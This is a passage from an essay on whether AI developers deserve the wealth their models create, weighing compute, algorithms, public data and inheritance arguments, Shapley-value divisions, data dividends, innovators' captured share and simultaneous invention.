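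There are good reasons not to read these percentages as shares of contribution, which would give most of the credit to the people who paid for chips and little to the researchers. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute by multiplying the size of a model by the amount of text it trains on. Doubling the text therefore counts as doubling the compute, so some of the credit for compute belongs to the people who wrote the text. Every model in the sample also learned from human text, so comparing the models cannot show how much they needed it.

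The algorithms raise a different problem, because published work may still be private work. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without certain innovations, measured how much compute each one saved, and projected the results to the scale of 2023 models. They accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in compute efficiency over an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, which increases a model's size and its training text in equal proportion, contributed another factor of 3.7. Together these make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

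Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and Google's subsidiary DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule in 2022. It corrected a rule from a 2020 OpenAI paper that Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan co-wrote before co-founding Anthropic. So the most valuable algorithms came from private companies that let competitors use them. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot take credit for the Transformer, and the public can take credit only for the earlier research that Google's staff relied on.

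Gundlach and colleagues also found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. It adds little for a company with few chips, but a company with many would waste most of them without it. This makes it hard to say how much of the result came from the architecture and how much from the chips. The exact numbers are also uncertain because, as Epoch AI points out, the projection to 2023 extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

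*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compared the gains from better data with those from better model designs. The experimenters trained small models using combinations of designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Most of the datasets were selections from the same collection of web pages, so the improvement in data came largely from the engineers who chose which pages to keep rather than from the people who wrote them. The experimenters add that the main value of better designs may have been to make enormous training runs possible, which small models cannot show.

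Recent evidence is more favorable to the companies. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 predicted text about equally well after their initial training, yet o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o only 127. Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful answers, accounts for much of the difference. Progress in initial training has also sped up. OpenAI's models have improved at predicting the company's own code about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to calculations in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

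These figures do not measure how much of the improvement came from private methods. Companies have become more secretive since Google published the Transformer. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that even releasing the prediction figures "took some consideration" because they would help competitors. If unpublished methods turn out to make AGI possible, its developers will have a better claim than the developers of earlier models did. But nobody outside the companies can check this yet. Epoch AI found that estimates of yearly progress from better algorithms and data ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

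### Public money and users

Governments paid for much of the underlying science when companies had little interest in it. The US Defense Department funded the network that grew into the internet. The US Air Force supported Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's early work on reinforcement learning, and for decades Canada funded Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks. Public money still pays for some of the work. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute helped fund *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), a study of how data quality affects language models.

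Adding up the grants would not measure the public's contribution, because the total depends on how far back one goes and a small grant in 1980 may have mattered more than a billion-dollar data centre. Taxpayers also got what they were promised, usually published knowledge that anyone could use, including AI companies. They could have asked for a share of later profits, as a venture capitalist would, but mostly did not.

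Users' prompts and ratings help a company see which answers people want, but there is no good public estimate of how much they contribute. A user's claim is probably weaker than a writer's, since most users chose to deal with the company and get a service in return.

### The collective inheritance argument

Critics of the developers often appeal to the *collective inheritance*, meaning the knowledge, data, institutions and infrastructure that past and present generations have built. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics who co-wrote one of the first AI programs in the 1950s, made a short version of the argument in his essay "UBI and the Flat Tax" (2000). The blog posts *Herbert Simon, dirty socialist* (archerships, 2003) and *UBI and Flat Tax* (Under the Name of Reason, 2010) reproduce parts of the essay.

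Simon compared incomes in rich and poor countries. Suppose a bus driver earns $50,000 a year in Norway, and an equally skilled and hardworking driver earns $5,000 in a poor country. The extra $45,000 comes from living among good roads, reliable courts, educated passengers and productive companies. Simon called these advantages social capital. He estimated that they produce at least 90 per cent of income in rich societies, and concluded that a 90 per cent income tax would return this wealth to its "real owners". He suggested a rate of 70 per cent, which he thought would leave people with about three times what they had earned through their own effort.

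Outside Norway, the driver would earn 90 per cent less, but the bus would earn nothing without a driver. Simon shows only that social capital is necessary for most of the income, not that it deserves most of the credit. The claim that AI models are worthless without public data has the same limit, since it shows only that the data is necessary.

Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly developed the argument in a 2008 book about inherited knowledge. Dollars & Sense's *Unjust Deserts by Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly* traces its parts to earlier economists. In outline, it runs:

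1. People deserve what their own efforts produce.
2. Some income, such as the rent on well-placed land, comes from outside forces and not from the owner's efforts (David Ricardo).
3. Society as a whole should have such income (John Stuart Mill).
4. In an advanced economy, most income depends on knowledge that people inherited, so most of it belongs to society too.

According to the publisher's summary of Alperovitz and Daly's *Unjust Deserts*, up to 90 per cent of current output, and perhaps more, comes from inherited knowledge. Their main example is the investor Warren Buffett, who has said that society is responsible for much of what he earned. If he is right, they ask in a passage quoted in The Nation's *Spreading the Wealth*, doesn't society deserve a very significant share of those earnings?

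Economics offers a reason why markets do not pay for this inheritance. Twice as many workers and machines can produce twice as much with the same ideas, because using an idea does not use it up. Let output be Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, where A is knowledge, K is machines and L is labour. If every worker and machine receives its marginal product, owners of machines get 30 per cent of Y and workers get 70 per cent, which leaves nothing for A, however large it is. When knowledge doubles, wages and profits double, but the people who provided the knowledge get none of the increase unless they hold a patent or something like it. Vollrath (2016), in *The Returns to Societal Capital*, applies this reasoning to trust and the size of the market, and concludes that labour and capital collect returns that could have gone to what people inherited or created together.

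In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders applies this argument to AI. He writes that AI rests on books, songs, code and research "spanning generations", and quotes Altman's remark that the models learned from humanity's collective experience and knowledge. His version is more concrete than Simon's because developers copied particular books and web pages and could in principle list them, whereas it is hard to trace how a bus driver benefits from Newton.

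### Replies to the inheritance argument

Anyone could read the Transformer paper, but very few people went on to build a leading model. Shared knowledge therefore cannot explain why the founders of Anthropic are so much richer than others who had access to it. This is a good reason to credit the founders with what they achieved beyond what others did with the same material, but not with the material itself. Access was also less equal than it seems, because the paper is not much use without the money to buy chips. If the material really was open to all, another company might soon have done the same thing, which would reduce what the founders added.

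Many contributors have already been paid or did not want payment. Engineers, chipmakers and publishers such as The Atlantic and Vox Media agreed to a price. Wikipedia's editors let anyone reuse their articles, and many programmers release code under licences that allow commercial use. Kandpal and Raffel accept that such permission may reduce what developers owe. But most people who wrote on the web wrote for human readers and could not have foreseen language models. Some site owners have since asked AI companies not to crawl their sites, and Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that the companies routinely ignore these requests.

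If some of what went into AGI really was a gift to the developers, they owe nothing for it, but they have not earned it either. The same is true of a farmer whose neighbour gives him a field.

Nobody alive did the work of dead scientists, and the dead cannot be paid for it. If heirs cannot deserve a reward for a founder's work, the public cannot deserve one for Newton's. Nobody alive deserves the income that depends on Newton's work, so Alperovitz and Daly need another reason to share it equally. Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, argues that their case for redistribution fails. One could answer that it is natural to divide something equally when nobody has a special claim to it, as when two strangers find a banknote in the street. That seems right to many people, but it is a principle of fairness, not of desert. The objection matters less for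 training data than for mathematics, because most web pages are under thirty years old and most of their authors are probably still alive.

Using what other people made does not always create a debt. Kandpal and Raffel, who want developers to pay authors, describe a software engineer who reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, makes an employer's product much faster and gets a raise. Few people would say the engineer owes the blogger part of that raise. A book is also still there after a model has learned from it, which weakens Sanders's comparison of human knowledge with Norway's oil, since Norway no longer has a barrel once it sells it.

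An AI model differs from the engineer in an important way, because its owner can sell its work on a vast scale, in competition with the people whose writing it learned from. A blogger who loses readers to a chatbot may have a claim for that harm. An author whose writing was just as useful for training but who lost nothing would not share that claim, while a translator who lost work to AI might have one without having written any of the training text.

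These replies suggest that society may not be owed 90 per cent of the wealth from AGI, but none of them shows that the developers deserve that share.

### Who the heirs are

If the people who wrote the training text are entitled to a share of the wealth, each should be paid according to how much they wrote. At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, someone who wrote a hundred 2,000-word blog posts would get $428, and someone who had never written anything online would get nothing. Most web pages do not identify their authors in machine-readable form, so a payment office could not find most of the people it owed. Nick Vincent, a researcher who has studied payments for data since 2019, advises against trying to pay individuals for past use. He would tax companies' reliance on shared data and spend the money on broad groups or public goods.

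Sanders describes the resource as the knowledge and labour "of mankind", but his fund would pay the American people, who are about 4 per cent of mankind. Half of Anthropic would be worth about $3,200 for each American, or $134 for each person on Earth. A national fund is easier to set up, and Vincent thinks national or regional funds are more realistic, with some of the money going to global purposes. But he also says a single global fund is morally attractive because the data came from many countries. If Americans should be paid because people everywhere created the data, it is hard to see why a Kenyan programmer whose code is in the dataset should get nothing.

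The argument may also not support equal shares. In LPE Project's *You Didn't Earn That*, Behrle concludes only that the market gives individual workers more credit than they can claim. This conclusion reduces the share a founder deserves but doesn't make it equal to everyone else's.

The philosopher Sean Aas defends equality more directly in *You Didn't Build That* (2019). He starts from basic institutions, such as property and contract law, which make it much easier for people to produce things together. These institutions exist largely because people comply with them, so everyone who complies helps to produce whatever the institutions make possible, and has a claim on it. Some people do more than others to maintain the institutions, but Aas argues that they are also responsible for others doing less. A judge, for instance, does more for the legal system than a shop assistant, but also keeps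 someone else from holding that post. Aas concludes that everyone who complies has an equal claim on what the institutions produce.

Aas's argument avoids several of the replies to Alperovitz and Daly, because the people who comply with the law are alive and their claim does not depend on whether a book is still there after training. But their claim does depend on which institutions they uphold. A farmer in Malawi does little to uphold the courts that protect Anthropic's property, so the argument fits a national fund better than a global one, except where companies rely on international rules. The argument also applies to all wealth that depends on the law, so it gives no reason to treat AI companies differently from supermarkets. And equal claims on what institutions produce do not extend to all of a developer's wealth, since the developer's own work contributes to it too.

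In the 1790s, Thomas Paine proposed a way to separate the value of private work from the value of shared resources. As The Weekly Sift's *Social Capital and Inequality* (2017) explains, he thought that people who cleared and drained land should own the value they had added, but not the land itself, for which they owed society rent. On this model, AI developers would keep the value their engineering added, and everyone would share the value of the human knowledge the developers started with. Paine's landowners could estimate the rent from the price of an uncleared field nearby. Engineering and knowledge are much harder to price separately in AI, because a system needs both to answer a customer's question, and the engineering would be worth almost nothing alone.

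## Dividing a joint product: marginal product and the Shapley value

The contribution principle is easiest to apply when people work side by side. In The Inequality Podcast's *Thomas Mulligan Transcript* (2026), Mulligan gives the example of a community garden. If Anne contributes twice as much as Beth to the harvest, she deserves twice as much of it. But suppose Anne has the only seeds and Beth has the only water. Nothing grows without both, so each can truthfully say that the whole harvest depends on her.

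AI has the same problem. Suppose a laboratory and the public input (the data, science and infrastructure that came from outside it) together produce a surplus of $100 billion a year, and neither could produce any of it alone. Removing either one would eliminate the whole surplus, so each has a marginal product of $100 billion a year. Paying both their marginal product would take $200 billion a year, twice the surplus.

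The rule can also pay out too little. If either of two power companies could supply a data centre by itself, losing one would make no difference. Each therefore has a marginal product of zero, even though the data centre cannot run without electricity.

### When marginal products add up

The best-known version of this objection comes from the economist Amartya Sen's 1982 review of a book by P. T. Bauer. Bauer held that the incomes of prosperous people are normally produced by those people and the resources they own. In a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014), Sen answered that almost all production is interdependent. He wrote that marginal products help a manager decide where to use additional resources, but do not show how much each resource has produced. He described the belief that they do as a fiction, "more convenient for some than for others". *Further rebuttal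 of just desert theory* (Bruenig, 2012) argues that no part of a finished car can be attributed to any one contributor, since making it takes metal, rubber, oil for the plastics, workers to extract and assemble these materials, and machines that other workers built with other machines.

Sen allowed that marginal products add up under special assumptions. The standard ones are that doubling every input exactly doubles the output, and that each supplier is small compared with the whole. Suppose machines K and labour L produce output F(K, L). If output always grows in step with the inputs, then F(tK, tL) = t × F(K, L) for any number t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t, and then setting t to 1, gives

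K × (marginal product of a machine) + L × (marginal product of a worker) = F(K, L).

The payments use up all the output. In the earlier formula Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, 30 per cent goes to machines and 70 per cent to labour. But 1 per cent more knowledge, A, also raises output by 1 per cent. Paying for knowledge at its marginal product would therefore take another 100 per cent of Y, and the claims would again come to 200 per cent.

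Even when the theorem holds, it describes only the effects of small changes. The workers' 70 per cent is the effect of one more worker multiplied by the number of workers. If all of them left, the whole output would be lost. Sen thought Bauer had confused these two quantities. The difference between them is enormous for training data, because marginal product gives writers almost nothing if they claim one at a time but the whole product if they claim as a group.

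Behrle defends marginal product against part of Sen's attack. Sen was right that a worker whose marginal product is one chair need not have built any particular chair. But the difference a worker makes can still measure how important the worker was as a cause of the output, and philosophers such as Robert Northcott have worked out ways to measure this since Sen wrote. Behrle's reply is sound, but it does not help to divide $100 billion, because two contributors can both be completely important causes but cannot both receive all the money.

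In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Bauer complained that Sen had not explained how he himself would treat joint production. Sen replied that it becomes a central moral problem only for someone who ties rewards to productivity. A utilitarian or a follower of Rawls can divide the surplus without knowing who produced it. Anyone who argues that developers deserve their wealth because they created it needs to know how much of it they produced.

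### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint product so that the shares always add up to the total. Suppose the parties join a project one at a time, and each receives whatever its arrival adds to the output. A party's *Shapley value* is the average of what it receives over all possible orders of arrival.

To write this as a formula, let there be n parties, and let v(S) be what a group S could produce without anyone else. If S has s members, the share of party i is

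φ(i) = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and s! means s × (s − 1) × … × 1. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

One laboratory and one public input, both essential, can arrive in only two orders. The first to arrive adds nothing, because it can produce nothing alone, and the second adds $100 billion. Each arrives second in one of the two orders, so each gets an average of $50 billion.

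*SHAPE* (2022), a study of how much different kinds of data contribute to an AI model, lists four conditions that define a fair division:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two parties that would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the same parties make two products, each party's share of the combined output is the sum of its shares of the two.

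The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four conditions. The proof breaks any project into simple ones, in which a certain group produces a fixed amount if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. In a simple project, the dummy condition gives outsiders nothing, and efficiency and symmetry split the product equally among the members. By additivity, each person's share in the original project is the sum of their shares in the simple ones.

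### Who counts as a party

Suppose either of two laboratories, A and B, could produce the full $100 billion with the public input. A, B and the public input can be added in six orders. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | Public input adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, public | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, A, public | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, public, B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, public, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
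| Public, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Public, B, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| **Average** | **16.7** | **16.7** | **66.7** |

The public input gets two thirds and each of the two laboratories gets a sixth. With k interchangeable laboratories, the public input earns the $100 billion unless it arrives first, so its share is k/(k + 1). With five, it gets $83.3 billion and each laboratory gets $3.3 billion.

Real laboratories are not perfect substitutes. If B could produce only $80 billion with the public input, and adding B to A made no difference, the public input would get $63.3 billion, A $23.3 billion and B $13.3 billion. A would get $10 billion more than B because of its lead, but most of the money would still go to the public input, which neither laboratory can replace.

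Suppose there is again only one laboratory, but the public input is counted as three essential parties (data, science and infrastructure). Each of the four parties arrives last in a quarter of the orders, so each gets $25 billion. The laboratory's share falls from half to a quarter, although nobody has done anything differently.

The laboratory could also count its founders, engineers and investors separately, on the grounds that all of them were essential. If the public input still counts as one party, the private side gets $75 billion. If both sides split into three, each gets $50 billion again. In general, if m essential parties are private and n are public, the private side gets m/(m + n) of the total.

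There is no agreed list of AI's parts, and each contributor's share depends on which list is used. Lorente's *Value Creation and Value Capture in AI* divides AI into data, architecture and computing power. If all three are essential, a laboratory that designed the architecture would get a third of the surplus, or two thirds if it were also credited for computing power it had bought. If the list instead had six essential inputs, including users' prompts and the developer's own engineering, the engineering would get a sixth. The earlier estimate that a founder who depends on ten other groups might keep an eleventh of $29 billion uses the same arithmetic, so it also depends on how the groups are divided.

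### How the inputs combine

The number of parties matters less when no single one is essential. Suppose 500 million people supply training data, and each adds the same amount as long as the laboratory is present. On average, half of them arrive before the laboratory, so the laboratory adds half of the $100 billion when it arrives and gets $50 billion. The suppliers share the other $50 billion, which is $100 each. Dividing them into a billion smaller suppliers would halve each payment and leave the laboratory's share unchanged.

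If instead every one of the 500 million suppliers were essential, the laboratory would be one of 500,000,001 equal parties, each getting about $200 a year.

Neither description fits training data very well, because the first books a model learns from improve it more than the last ones do. Suppose the laboratory with a fraction x of the data can produce 100 × x^a billion dollars. The laboratory is equally likely to arrive at any point, so its average contribution is 100/(1 + a) billion. When a is 1, output is proportional to the amount of data, and the laboratory gets half. When a is 0.5, a quarter of the data is enough for half of the output, and the laboratory gets two thirds. When a is 0.1, it gets 91 per cent. The suppliers get more if the system needs most of the data to work well. When a is 3, for example, the laboratory gets a quarter.

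Nobody knows the right value of a. Researchers have measured how a model's prediction errors fall as it trains on more text, but a small reduction in errors could make a system slightly or vastly more profitable.

Behrle's magic house, which returned a hundred bushels of wheat for each one put in, shows how strongly the result can depend on such details. If any single worker could have built it, the Shapley value gives 1,000 bushels to the worker who put in ten and 100 to each of the others, the same as their marginal products. If the house needs any fifty workers, she gets about 563 and the others get about 104 each. If it needs ninety-nine, she gets only 127 and the others get 109 each. Marginal products are the same in all three cases, because losing any one worker would leave the house standing.

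The split also depends on what each side could produce alone. If universities and volunteers could use the public input to build a weaker system worth $40 billion, the public side would get that $40 billion plus half of the remaining $60 billion, and the laboratory would get the other $30 billion.

The basic Shapley value also counts orders that could never happen, such as a laboratory training a model before anyone has written anything. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes a version that accounts for which stages of production depend on others. Such corrections can make sense within a chain of data processing, but they are a dangerous guide to who deserves what. If only the real historical order counted, the laboratory would get the entire $100 billion because it arrives after the writers and scientists. And by the same reasoning, if the system earns nothing until somebody uses it, the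 customer who types a question would get everything instead, because the customer arrives even later.

### Attempts to value data

Computer scientists already use these ideas to value training data. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced Data Shapley in 2019. It scores each item in a dataset by how much the item improves a model, averaged over possible subsets of the other data. Zou told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that such scores could become a basis for paying people for the data they produce, down to a single online search or click on Netflix.

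The calculation takes an enormous amount of computation. Twenty suppliers can form just over a million possible groups, and in principle each group requires training a separate model. For the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement, the number of groups has more than 145,000 digits. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a sample of groups or find shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

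*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes paying royalties this way. Its method measures how likely a model is to produce a given image or text after training on different combinations of copyright owners' work, then divides the royalties in proportion to the owners' Shapley values. The paper acknowledges that very small sources would get tiny, unreliable payments, because random differences between models trained on the same data can be larger than the effect of one person's work.

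The proposal also sets aside part of the revenue for the developer because training costs so much. The royalty formula therefore determines how owners divide the rest, but not how large their portion should be. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) includes the model as a party alongside the artists. That is closer to the dispute between developers and the public, but the model's share would still need to be divided among everyone who made the model possible.

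Owners can also manipulate these schemes. Suppose a publisher and a laboratory are both essential, and each gets half. The publisher then moves half of its archive to a new company that it owns. If both halves of the archive are essential, there are now three essential parties, and the publisher's two companies collect two thirds. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls this the shell company attack. It proposes royalties that reflect the individual works in a collection, however the owners group them. That could work for images, where the obvious smallest unit is a single image. Science and infrastructure have no such unit, since one could count papers, researchers, universities or whole countries.

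Another approach is to choose the groups openly. Eric Bax's *Computing a Data Dividend* (2019), which Vincent lists among the early work on paying people for data, uses Shapley values for individual contributions and Owen values for groups. An Owen value is calculated using only the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. If data, science and infrastructure form one group and the laboratory is on its own, the laboratory gets half and the three public parts get a sixth each. Without the group, each of the four would get a quarter. Owen values make the choice of groups explicit but provide no basis for choosing one set of groups over another.

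In a 2023 paper, *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, Vincent and Brent Hecht criticised "meritocratic" data valuation, which pays people according to how much their own data helped. In an earlier simulation with two other researchers, they found that apparently harmless choices in designing a dividend could concentrate the money on a few people, or pay some demographic groups much more than others. These effects are especially hard to defend when the measurements are noisy. A writer whose style was rare in the dataset could get many times as much as an equally good writer whose style was common.

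Vincent now thinks individual valuations can make sense in a market, where people agree on terms before they supply their data. He also proposes a tax on companies' reliance on shared data, and would start by attributing half of an AI company's excess profit to that data. He calls this figure a placeholder. It matches the Shapley division between one laboratory and one public input, but he does not derive it from that or any other calculation.

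Despite this work, no AI company has given equity to the people who supplied the data or publicly proposed doing so, according to RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership*. RadicalxChange, which campaigns for such equity, thinks no single company can afford to go first.

### Mulligan's decomposition of an AI model

Mulligan's *What Do AI Companies Deserve?*, published in *AI & Ethics*, is the most direct attempt to apply Shapley's rule to the developers' claim. He announced it in *AI distribution and Shapley value* (2026). The paper separates what developers contribute to their models, such as fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to particular tasks or ways of responding), from what other people or the public contribute, such as algorithms and training data. Mulligan accepts that companies supply some of their own algorithms.

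His argument starts from the view that people and companies should get what they deserve. Since AI companies do not contribute important elements of their models, they do not deserve all the income those models bring in. Mulligan uses the Shapley value to divide a model among its sources, and concludes that this general result is robust and that the income AI companies deserve is "plausibly small". He includes ordinary firms that use AI in production as well as the laboratories. If a bank makes an extra $1 billion by replacing staff with a language model, the bank may have contributed even less to the model than its developer did. (The second half of the paper proposes taxing AI systems according to their ability.)

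It is hard to deny that companies deserve less than all of their income, because the Shapley value gives a share to any outside input that is essential to a model, however the parties are counted. The claim that they deserve only a small share needs more support, because the figure depends on who gets credit for each part and how the parts are counted. Suppose a model has four essential parts, each worth 25 per cent of the income: algorithms, public data, computing power and fine-tuning. A company that did only the fine-tuning deserves 25 per cent. If it also deserves half the credit for the algorithms, its share is 37.5 per cent, and if it gets the credit for the computing power it paid for as well, its share is 62.5 per cent. Counting public data as two essential parts, text and code, would reduce that 62.5 per cent to 50 per cent.

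A small share is most plausible for a company that has close competitors or relies on many essential outside inputs. It is less plausible if only one laboratory has the methods behind the final improvements. Diminishing returns to data also raise the developer's share. If a tenth of the text would have produced a system nearly as valuable, the writers' joint share could be well under half, even though a model trained on no text would be useless.

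Mulligan's approach may also produce different answers for different developers, because Google could claim credit for the Transformer while Anthropic and OpenAI could not. Some of the money that Anthropic doesn't deserve might therefore belong to Google rather than the public, unless publishing the Transformer amounted to giving it away.

### From a share of the product to a deserved share

Shapley designed his rule to estimate how much taking part in a game is worth to a player. This depends on how much the others need that player, which is not always a sign of merit. Suppose a landowner inherits the only road to a data centre. If the laboratory, the public input and the road are all essential, the landowner gets a third of the surplus. Most people would say the landowner deserves far less for merely owning a road.

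Like Bruenig, Mulligan separates what an asset contributes from what its owner deserves. On The Inequality Podcast, he says that an heir's invested $10 million contributes to the economy, but the contribution is not the heir's. The Shapley value cannot make this distinction, because it assigns a share to each listed party, whether that party is a person or an asset. If "capital" gets a quarter of an AI company's income, we still need a separate argument for how much of that quarter the investors deserve.

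Some of the four conditions also seem less obvious as principles of desert. The dummy condition gives nothing to someone who spent years on a method that failed, which is acceptable only if effort does not count toward desert. Efficiency requires the whole product to be divided among the parties, but perhaps nobody alive deserves the part that comes from dead scientists' work, even if "the public" is listed as a party.

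Additivity makes the calculation easier but has little to do with what anyone deserves. Without it, the other three conditions (efficiency, symmetry and the dummy condition) no longer single out the Shapley value. The nucleolus also meets them, and it chooses the division that leaves the most dissatisfied group as little dissatisfied as possible. With one laboratory and one public input, both rules give each side half. With two interchangeable laboratories, the nucleolus gives the public input all $100 billion, because if laboratory A asked for any money, the public could offer B slightly less. The Shapley value gives the two laboratories a third between them, and the three conditions can't settle which rule is right.

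A defender of the Shapley value could accept all this and still recommend it as a fair convention. When several parties were essential and nobody can separate their work, averaging over every order in which they could have joined favours none of them, so an arbitrator could reasonably use it to settle a dispute. But the shares would then come from a fair procedure for dividing wealth among competing claims, and a developer could not cite its share as proof that it created that much of the wealth.

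The Shapley value also conflicts with the idea that people deserve things because of facts about themselves. When a second, equally good laboratory opens, the first one's share falls from $50 billion to $16.7 billion, although its staff are doing the same work. The newcomer also gets $16.7 billion, even if nobody ever needs its system. Defenders of contribution can reply that the value of what someone does depends on the alternatives, since bringing water to a village with no well helps more than bringing it to a village with three. That is a reasonable way to judge how useful the laboratory is, but a stranger way to judge what its founders deserve, because a reward they had already earned by building their system would shrink when a competitor finished another.

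## Estimating what would have happened without these developers

Suppose one laboratory builds AGI a year before a rival would have. The world would have had the later surplus anyway, so the first laboratory has added about a year's worth. The size of a developer's contribution therefore depends on what others would have done, which nobody can observe. Critics think developers add little because their rivals are so close behind. Developers can reply that innovators usually keep only a tiny part of the value they create, so even a large fortune may be a small share of the benefit.

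### How much innovators usually keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated this share in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Suppose a company finds a way to make a $100 product for $90. If it still charges $100, it keeps the whole saving, and if it charges $90, its customers get it all. Nordhaus could not measure this split invention by invention, so he used figures for US business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He compared productivity growth, which shows how fast costs were falling, with profits above the normal return on capital. If innovators kept much of each saving, faster productivity growth should have brought much higher profits.

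Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 7 per cent of the saving at first, and then lost about a fifth of this extra profit each year as competitors caught up. In the example, the company would charge $90.70 and keep 70 cents per product in the first year, 56 cents in the second and less than 8 cents after ten years. He concluded that innovators captured about 2.2 per cent of an innovation's value to society over its whole life.

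The economist Don Boudreaux points out in *What a Bargain!* (Cafe Hayek, 2004) that society pays $2.20 for every $100 of benefit from innovation. If AGI produced a surplus of $10 trillion a year and developers captured the same 2.2 per cent, they would get $220 billion a year and everyone else would get $9.78 trillion. A developer who thinks this is too little could argue that even a 5 per cent share would leave 95 per cent for other people.

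Nordhaus's estimate of what innovators receive doesn't establish what they deserve. His total includes all the gains from rising productivity, some of which came from public research or from inventions that someone else would soon have made. He also suggested that innovators may work for so little because they overestimate their chances.

AGI developers might keep far more than 2.2 per cent. Innovators' profits usually fall because rivals copy their innovations, but few companies can afford enough chips to copy a leading AI model, and developers now keep many of their methods secret. A company whose AI speeds up its own research might also extend its lead. Replacing workers could raise developers' share further. In the earlier clerk example, the AI system's owner gained 180 per cent of the surplus because part of the gain was income the clerk had lost.

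Developers might also keep less of the benefit. Some developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that AI models will become a commodity if open ones stay nearly as good at a fraction of the price, which would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' profit margins. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, already processes over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. But if developers keep little because others can easily do the same thing, then some of the benefit would have come without them.

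### Simultaneous invention

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. In 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). The chemist Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries unpublished, and others later made them again.

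The law professor Mark Lemley found much the same in technology. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, he cites surveys of hundreds of important inventions showing that two or more teams produced almost all of them at nearly the same time. The exceptions often began with an accident.

Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists like these show that simultaneous invention happens, but not how often. He looked for studies that start from all discoveries instead of the famous coincidences. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said someone had beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5 per cent of being beaten over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure they work out, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. For US patents the figure was about 0.02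 per cent.

Clancy used these rates to estimate how long the world might wait for someone else to make the same discovery. If the chance of that is 2 to 3 per cent each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody makes the discovery within twenty years. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody makes it falls to 12 per cent. He thinks a higher rate is plausible for ideas that people can see will be important, because many more people look for them.

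*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* supports this with a study of 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. More than one person had attempted the invention or described a workable version of it in 105 cases, and more than one had succeeded or come close in 72 (38 per cent). Inventors are probably more replaceable than these figures suggest, because people tend to stop working on a problem once somebody else has solved it.

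Everybody can see that AGI will be important, so it probably has many potential inventors. The importance of some steps toward it was less obvious. Google's researchers tested the Transformer mainly on translation in 2017, and few people expected it to become the basis for systems worth trillions of dollars. Clancy thinks progress is most fragile when an idea's importance becomes clear only afterwards. If so, some of the people who were hardest to replace may have published their work and never owned shares in the companies that now profit most from it.

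Merton (1963) also qualified his slogan in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, writing that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. Historians rarely know how many people tried to solve a problem and failed, even when they know who solved it.

### How close the rivals are

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead lasted little more than three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings based on people's votes between pairs of models. In March 2026 Anthropic led OpenAI by only 22 points, which means people would prefer its model about 53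 per cent of the time. By late November the two companies' best models had the same score on another measure, according to Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026).

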